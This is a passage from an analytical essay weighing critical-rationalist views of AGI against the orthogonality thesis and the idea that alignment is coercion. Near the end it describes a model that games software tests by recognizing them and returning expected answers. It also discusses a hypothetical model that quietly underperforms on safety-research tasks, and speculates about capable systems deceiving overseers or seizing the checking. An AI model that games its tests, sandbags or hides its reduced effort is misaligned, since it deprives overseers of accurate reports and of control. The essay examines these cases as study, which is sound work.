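Hackethal's comments on animals are relevant to the second possibility. He agrees with Deutsch that critical ability is all or nothing, but also says that people sometimes just carry out "automated routines", as sleepwalkers do. A mind that can criticize anything may therefore leave much uncriticized, possibly including its main goal.

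Müller and Cannon also objected that the usual theory seems to let an AI think some thoughts and not others. An AI that wants to win at the board game Go is supposed to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off. They asked why it wouldn't also realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström replies that it could consider the idea but might conclude that it is false, just as a more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping promises isn't better in itself.

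That reply assumes that "better" means better by the agent's own standard, which a believer in objective morality denies. Häggström admits a related weakness in his answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and switch goals. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for this reason would never have had paperclip maximization as its goal. He now calls this answer somewhat circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The factory example has the same limitation because it starts with an agent that decides by its utility function. A critical rationalist can accept all the arithmetic and still deny that a creative mind could be such an agent.

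### Armstrong's case without utility functions

Armstrong doesn't need that assumption. He says the thesis is trivially true of an AI whose utility function is a separate part that a programmer can replace. He then sets such designs aside because people and neural networks aren't built like that.

Armstrong asks what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. They must believe that, for some goal, a human society could spend a million years and huge resources trying to build an effective agent with that goal and would be bound to fail. They must also believe that a society that badly wanted to achieve the goal itself could not pursue it effectively. Armstrong thinks this second belief contradicts everything we know about human nature. He defines intelligence as effectiveness at achieving goals, whatever happens inside the agent, whereas Hackethal cares about what happens inside. But the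 example of a society applies under either view, since everyone agrees that humans are creative.

Armstrong draws a comparison with employment. People have taken money to organize the logistics of genocides and to write emotional press releases they didn't agree with. He suggests combining employee and employer in one program, with a capable mind that wants its pay and a simple supervisor that pays it according to measured progress toward some goal, such as making paperclips. The whole program would then look for creative ways to make paperclips, even though the mind inside it didn't originally care about them.

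A critical rationalist could reply that the arrangement would be unreliable, because the worker might fool the supervisor or decide it no longer wants the pay, as human employees do. But plenty of people have served terrible institutions capably for their whole careers. This shows that creative minds can pursue a bad goal for decades, though not that they could do it forever. I find this evidence more convincing than the factory arithmetic because it comes from real creative minds.

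The strong form of the thesis is easier to doubt. The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* considers AIs that could switch between arbitrary goals while running. According to the post, full generality is too inefficient to be the normal case, so most designs will sacrifice some of it. In a mind with less generality, goals and abilities might be so mixed together that a designer couldn't simply insert a love of paperclips, and the mind itself might also find its goals hard to change.

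### Whether moral knowledge would change its mind

Some people assume that a smart AI would find the right morality. Armstrong's paper *General purpose intelligence* is meant to make them argue for that view instead, according to an informal note in an online version. Critical rationalists do argue for it. They think there are objective moral truths, and that people discover them as they discover everything else, by guessing and criticizing. A mind that is good at creating knowledge should therefore get better at morality too.

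In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch accepts that facts can't prove a moral claim, but he points out that they can't prove a scientific theory either. Facts can still discredit the explanation that makes a moral claim seem reasonable. For example, if an enslaved American had written a bestseller in the nineteenth century, it might have discredited the explanation behind many people's belief that Providence intended black people to be slaves, even though it would not have logically refuted that belief.

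This is a good account of how people's morals can improve, but it only works when those morals rest on explanations that can be refuted. If an AGI wanted paperclips because it thought they made people happy, a survey showing that they don't might change its mind. The paperclip maximizer doesn't want paperclips for any reason, so no fact about the world can undermine its goal.

Häggström argues that for morality to change the maximizer's mind, there must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, though he doesn't rule it out. Deutsch argues for the first claim, and the second more or less follows from it if an AGI can understand anything that can be understood. The critical rationalists still have to establish the third.

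Human history gives critical rationalists little support. Armstrong lists scientists whose intelligence didn't make them good, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who became a prominent Nazi, and Ted Kaczynski. Kaczynski gave up a career in mathematics, spent years mailing bombs, and wrote a long essay to explain why. He was plainly able to revise his goals. A critical rationalist can say that he made a mistake and that more criticism would have corrected it. That may be true, but we still wouldn't know how long the correction would have taken.

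EpistemicHope suspects that an AGI would be harder to persuade than a person. Moral arguments move people partly because they appeal to feelings that evolution gave us, such as empathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. A mind without those feelings might follow every step of an argument and not care about the conclusion. EpistemicHope guesses that many high-functioning sociopaths would turn down a cure. If so, growing up among people and hearing their moral arguments isn't always enough to make someone care about morality. The critical rationalists could answer that an AGI would get its values from human culture, as they think people mostly do, but they would have to explain why culture sometimes fails to pass those values on to people.

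If a mind keeps revising its final goal, the orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it would always settle on the same one. Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between these two, in which a mind might settle on one of a limited number of goals, some good and some terrible, depending on where it started.

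## What the argument implies for AI risk and alignment

Hackethal discussed AI risk with Lövgren in the *Do Explain* episode *Why Worrying About AI Is Racist*. Lövgren's notes list topics including induction, the difference between AI and AGI, the universality of computation and AI risk. They don't list race or explain the title, so "racist" could be a literal accusation, an analogy or a joke.

The closest written argument is in Deutsch's *Creative Blocks*, which Hackethal recommends to listeners. Deutsch says that enslaving all intelligence would be catastrophically wrong, and that enslaving only the intelligence that doesn't look like us would be little better. This is a reason not to mistreat AGIs for what they are made of, but it doesn't show that everyone who worries about them is prejudiced. Someone who feared AGIs only because they run on silicon would be making much the same mistake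 as a racist, but most people who worry about AGI point to things it might do, such as think very fast or copy itself, which would be worrying in anyone.

### Rights and upbringing

In a passage that Gizmodo quotes from the essay, Deutsch says that treating AGIs like any other program would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny". He also calls it cruelty to children, because programming a running AGI means educating it and debating with it, about morals as well as facts. A programmer can fix a rounding error in accounting software by correcting the line, but would have to give an AGI reasons to change its opinion about eating meat, and might lose the argument.

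Deutsch adds that ignoring AGIs' rights would be likely to end in disaster, since "creative beings cannot be enslaved forever." So he thinks AGIs could be dangerous, at least if people mistreat them. This warning has only modest historical support, since slavery lasted for thousands of years and most slave revolts failed. The Haitian revolt succeeded, but only after thirteen years of war. The moral case for AGI rights doesn't depend on Deutsch's prediction and is stronger without it.

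People outside Deutsch's circle have reached similar conclusions. Mawhorter, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, wrote in August 2025 that anyone who promises an AGI economy without scarcity is advocating slavery, perhaps without realizing it. The promise seems to assume that minds as capable as ours would work for nothing.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch predicts that super-fast AIs will never search the internet by reading billions of documents creatively, because they won't want to do it any more than humans do. But lawyers' assistants read thousands of dull documents for a salary, so an AGI might do the same if somebody paid it. AI agents already search large scientific literatures, and Deutsch would have to say that these agents aren't AGIs or that they don't search creatively.

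It is less clear how much of this Hackethal accepts. His podcast notes on the alleged dangers of AGI list the Pessimists Archive, which collects old panics about new technologies, so he presumably thinks fear of AI is another such panic. In March 2020 he recorded a short episode called *Value Alignment*, about how to ensure that an AGI does "the right thing" (the quotation marks are his). In another episode, he and the writer Logan Chipkin discussed what coercion does to people and connected economics to the theory of knowledge, and through it to AGI. They drew on *Taking Children Seriously*, a parenting philosophy Deutsch helped to found that rejects coercing children.

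Hackethal would therefore probably rather raise an AGI than control it. He doesn't say in any of these notes that AGIs should have legal rights or that alignment is coercion, so the arguments for both claims come from other people.

### Whether alignment is coercion

Alignment is the attempt to make an AI's goals fit what people want. A blunt case against it comes from the website of Elliot Temple, who writes about Popper and Deutsch. An anonymous reader quoted it in the comments on Häggström's *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022). The passage describes "friendly AI" as a form of built-in mind control, meant to produce a slave that can't disagree with its makers, and advocates full rights and citizenship for AGIs.

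Häggström answered that this argument would also make it wrong to bring up children to share our values, since a successful upbringing would make them slaves to those values. The reader replied that the wrong lies in denying freedom of thought, and that an aligned AGI surely couldn't think everything a human can. Häggström said it could, because otherwise it wouldn't be an AGI. He also saw no point in asking whether its goals would be "its own". He said that everybody's goals come from genes, upbringing and other influences, and that he is perfectly happy with his.

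The comparison with children works only up to a point. A daughter raised to be honest can still reject honesty later, and many children reject their parents' religion. Someone designing a very powerful AGI would want it to be more likely to keep the values it was taught. But if a drug made children agree with their parents for life, most people would find it monstrous, even though the children would be content and act on goals they fully endorsed.

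Even so, it is hard to call the drug coercive once it has worked, because there is no contrary will left to overrule. The philosopher Bales examines the equivalent case for AI in *Against Willing Servitude*. He defines an AI servant as one that people create to satisfy their desires or follow their orders, and calls it willing if it wants to serve and has no contrary desires. An employee who serves only for the wage isn't willing in this sense. Bales assumes that some future AIs will matter morally, and argues that making them willing servants would violate their autonomy. This argument fits the critical rationalists' case better than the comparison with slavery, since human slaves mostly wanted to be free.

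Both arguments apply only to AIs that matter morally. Deutsch and Hackethal deny that present AI models are creative, and therefore that they are people. If they are right, training these models, monitoring them or switching them off doesn't coerce anyone. Critical rationalists can still doubt that methods developed on such models will work on an AGI, but they can't call today's alignment research slavery without accepting that today's models are people.

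### A person who can make copies

Deutsch doesn't claim that AGIs would be harmless. In *Creative Blocks* he says that neither built-in laws against harming humans nor preventing an AGI from wanting paperclips addresses the real problem. He argues that an exceptionally creative person has always been able to be thousands of times as productive as most people, and to do enormous harm, and that this has nothing to do with AGIs.

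But a group of AGIs could match a much larger number of people, and the AGIs could all start with the same convictions. The passage from Temple's website says that an AGI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. It presents this as reassuring, because a thousand people are not a god. By the same estimate, though, a thousand such AGIs would match a million people.

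An AGI trying to acquire weapons that could kill nearly everyone would have an advantage over human conspirators because it could copy itself instead of recruiting. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to acquire such weapons, had to recruit chemists, train them and rely on their loyalty. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

A defender of Deutsch can say that the copies would be separate people as soon as they started running, so they might quarrel, and that everyone else would have AGIs on their side too. The topics listed for Deutsch's September 2025 interview on Sana's *Strange Loop Podcast* include why billions of AGI copies wouldn't speed up progress as expected. One plausible reason is that copies share blind spots, so a thousand copies of one physicist would discover less than a thousand different physicists would. That would somewhat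 reassure people who fear runaway research, but it is less reassuring about an attack, because agreement helps attackers and they may not need many new ideas.

Copying would also change what upbringing can achieve. Human parents have to start again with every child, but people who had raised one trustworthy AGI could copy it along with its education. They could also copy one that only seemed trustworthy. Deutsch asks in the essay what should happen if a rogue programmer creates billions of AGIs, and whether they would all get the vote. He doesn't answer, and existing laws are not much help because they assume that people multiply slowly.

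Governments could still pass new laws if AGIs had rights. They already license explosives and quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and neither practice involves controlling anyone's mind. A limit on how many copies an AGI may run, or a rule keeping it out of certain laboratories, could be compatible with treating it as a person. Critical rationalists would probably insist that the same rules apply to any human with the same powers.

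### Harm without a person

An AI doesn't have to be a person to be dangerous. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that superhuman minds are impossible and that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". Häggström objected in *Here Be Dragons* (2016) that robots might still be able to exterminate humanity, and that such a difference in military power would be important. He later added that being a universal explainer no more protects people from robots than it protects him from losing to Magnus Carlsen at chess.

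The anonymous reader objected that Deutsch never said universal explainers can't be wiped out. That is a fair reading, since the passage is about which ideas a mind can understand. It also means universality doesn't protect anyone from being killed, because a person can understand how a weapon works and still die from it.

Even if the critical rationalists are right that creative people can outwit an uncreative machine, the machine could kill many people first. Smallpox had no creativity, yet it killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977.

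Deutsch's followers can answer that dangerous machines are an old problem, and that engineers made boilers and aircraft safer without any theory of superintelligence. They are right, and this is a reason to work on AI safety. But engineers learned from boiler failures that were small enough to survive, and the argument doesn't show that they will be able to do the same with AI.

The line between tools and people may also be easier to cross than Deutsch thinks. The Deep Dish, the blog that published *AI Doom*, collected replies from readers who doubted the piece's claim that an AGI would need a very different kind of algorithm from a language model. One reader argued that powerful enough reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, would select for creativity and agency. Another said that companies had so far applied it mainly to math and code, where answers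 are easy to check, and would extend it to other areas later. Natural selection is a precedent, since it produced people without anyone having to understand creativity. But it took billions of years, so it doesn't show that a company's training run would be enough.

### Learning to please the grader

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described a danger that doesn't depend on an AI having a fixed goal. Training favors whatever scores well on what people can measure, and that can drift away from what they want. It may also favor systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

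Suppose a model is trained to repair software and is scored on how many tests the software passes. It could fix the fault, or it could write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Both methods get full marks, and if the second is easier, training will probably strengthen it. The model would then have learned to pass the tests without fixing the fault, even though nobody gave it a utility function like the paperclip maximizer's and it may have no single goal. A much more capable system with the same habit could deceive the people in charge or take control of the checking itself.

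Deutsch's theory of learning makes this more plausible. The child in his example couldn't tell from the man's hand movements what the groove was for, and a record of scores is just as ambiguous. It fits both "do what people need" and "do what the grader rewards", and more scores from the same grader won't distinguish between them.

The critical rationalists would probably say that this results from training a mind with rewards, and that people should give an AGI reasons instead. But a child also has to guess what her parents' reasons mean, and some children conclude that the important thing is not to get caught. Parents have an advantage because they were once children themselves and can often tell when a child has drawn that conclusion.

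Popper's followers also distrust forecasts of when such systems will arrive. Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates for AGI, and it applies equally to confident claims that AGI is far away.

### A model that holds back

A hypothetical case is harder to classify. A company gives a model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model does noticeably worse on the tasks described as safety research and doesn't say so.

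The gap is widest on tasks the model has expressed ethical doubts about, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. Those doubts are reasonable, and a person who had them might openly refuse the work.

A simple optimizer for the highest grade would try equally hard under both descriptions. An optimizer for obstructing safety research would explain the gap in effort, but it would not so easily explain the link with ethical doubts, unless the doubts were a pretense. One can always invent a utility function that fits what a system has already done, but that function explains nothing unless it also predicts what the system will do next.

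The model wouldn't look like Deutsch's "Totally Obedient Moron" either, but disobedience isn't enough to make it a person. Cats often disobey, and Deutsch doesn't count them as people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of reluctant employees stalling, and this one might only be reproducing the pattern. The link with ethical doubts also wouldn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work, because some other feature of the tasks could cause both.

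Deutsch has warned that disobedience is hard to test. In a short essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* (2021), he imagines disobedience as a compulsory school subject, presumably with extra credit for skipping the end-of-term test. The invented case partly avoids this paradox because nobody asks the model to disobey.

A better question for Deutsch's theory is whether the model can criticize its own doubts. Researchers could give it a sound argument that a particular experiment protects people and, for comparison, a bad argument of the same length. If only the sound argument improved its work, including on related tasks the argument didn't mention, that would be some evidence that the doubts are ideas it can revise. This might still not satisfy Deutsch, who says in the same essay that a test for thinking needs a thinking judge, and that a program isn't closer to being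 a person just because it keeps the judge unsure for longer.

In the meantime, the company would have to decide what to do. If the behavior is a fault in a tool, the company should retrain the model until the gap disappears. If the model is a person, Deutsch would presumably call this brainwashing and want the company to ask for the model's objections and answer them. Teaching the model to refuse openly makes sense either way, because the staff would then at least know which work it hadn't really tried to do.
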